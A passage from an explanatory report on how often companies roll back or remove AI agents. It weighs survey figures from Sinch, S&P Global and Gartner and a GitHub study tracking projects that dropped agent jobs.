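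Sinch, which sells software for communicating with customers, published a higher figure in May 2026 for what companies had already done. In its survey of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers, 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer service agent or something similar after launch. CX Dive presents this as three-quarters of enterprises, while CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* applies it only to those that had launched an agent.

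TechRadar adds that the figure means at least one agent, which makes a big difference. Suppose companies withdraw one agent in five, and each withdrawal is independent of the others. A company that has launched six agents then has a 74% chance of having withdrawn at least one, because

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

and yet 80% of all the agents would still be running. Sinch didn't publish these numbers of agents, so the example shows only that its headline is compatible with a fairly low rate of withdrawal.

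In the survey, the rate was higher, at 81%, among companies with mature controls. Sinch suggests that these companies notice failures sooner. They may also run more agents, which would make them more likely to withdraw at least one even if they supervised each agent no better than other companies do.

A rollback can also be temporary, since software teams often restore an earlier version of a program, fix the fault in the new one and release it again. Of the companies surveyed, 62% had agents live with customers and 88% expected to by the end of 2026, so few seem to have concluded that agents were a mistake.

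The reasons they gave match the risks described in earlier sections. Nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, 22% named invented answers or harm to the brand, and 16% couldn't work out what had gone wrong. Parcha had that last problem and solved it with a workflow, but the survey doesn't show how many companies did the same.

Broader figures about AI projects are even less useful, because they include chatbots, forecasting systems and other software that never chose its own steps. The Sociable cites a 2025 survey by S&P Global, a financial information company, in which 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, November 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals.

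The stated causes suggest that a narrower tool would not have saved many of these projects. S&P Global (2025) blamed skill shortages, poorly targeted uses, user rejection and poor accuracy. In Gartner's (2026) survey of IT managers, 38% of those who had setbacks blamed persistent skill gaps and 38% blamed poor or scarce data. They most often saw failures in self-repairing systems and in agents that manage work across several systems. A workflow with fixed steps might have handled some of that work better, but it would still have used the same bad data.

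### Following the same projects over time

Measuring the return to narrower tools properly would require a study that follows the same teams for a year or two and records who or what chose the steps at each point and why that changed. No published study seems to have done this. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest. It traces the history of code projects on GitHub up to early October 2026.

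GitHub can run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a change or reports a fault, and a job can start a coding agent. Ogenrwot and colleagues searched nearly 197,000 active projects and found 6,345 that had set up an agent this way at some point. The agents mostly reviewed changes or sorted reports, and only about 6% of the jobs still in place were for writing code.

The researchers estimate that 10% of projects removed all their agent jobs within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. In October, 72% of the 6,345 projects still had at least one agent job. This is higher than the 56% estimated to remain after a year because many projects had adopted agents less than a year earlier. The estimates account for these recent adopters.

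Losing 44% within a year is a lot, and it is the best sign so far that many developers try an agent and then remove it. But the files don't show why they were removed or what happened next. A team may have stopped using agents, switched to running the same agent on its programmers' own computers, or moved the job to a shared file outside the project. Some removals also came from a single decision applied to many projects. The software company Pulumi removed files that prepare GitHub's Copilot agent from 33 projects at once, and 32 projects related to the R programming language stopped on the same day in September 2026.

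The detailed histories cover only files that contained an agent at some point, so there is no comparable rate for ordinary jobs. Developers often delete old automation. The 44% for agents would suggest a modest problem if developers removed 30% of their ordinary jobs within a year, but a serious one if they removed only 5%.

Developers continued to adopt agents even as some removed them. Agents had appeared in 7.9% of projects less than a year old, compared with 2.6% of older ones. New projects may attract people who like new tools, but agents were more common there even though developers starting a project can leave them out.

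A study of how many developers returned to narrower tools would also have to count moves in the other direction. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that proposes improvements to recommendation software. Its developers started with a fixed sequence of steps and later let the model choose them, while ordinary code still controlled its permissions and budget. Parcha and Gumloop would count in both directions, because each company took the choice of steps away from a model and later gave it back.
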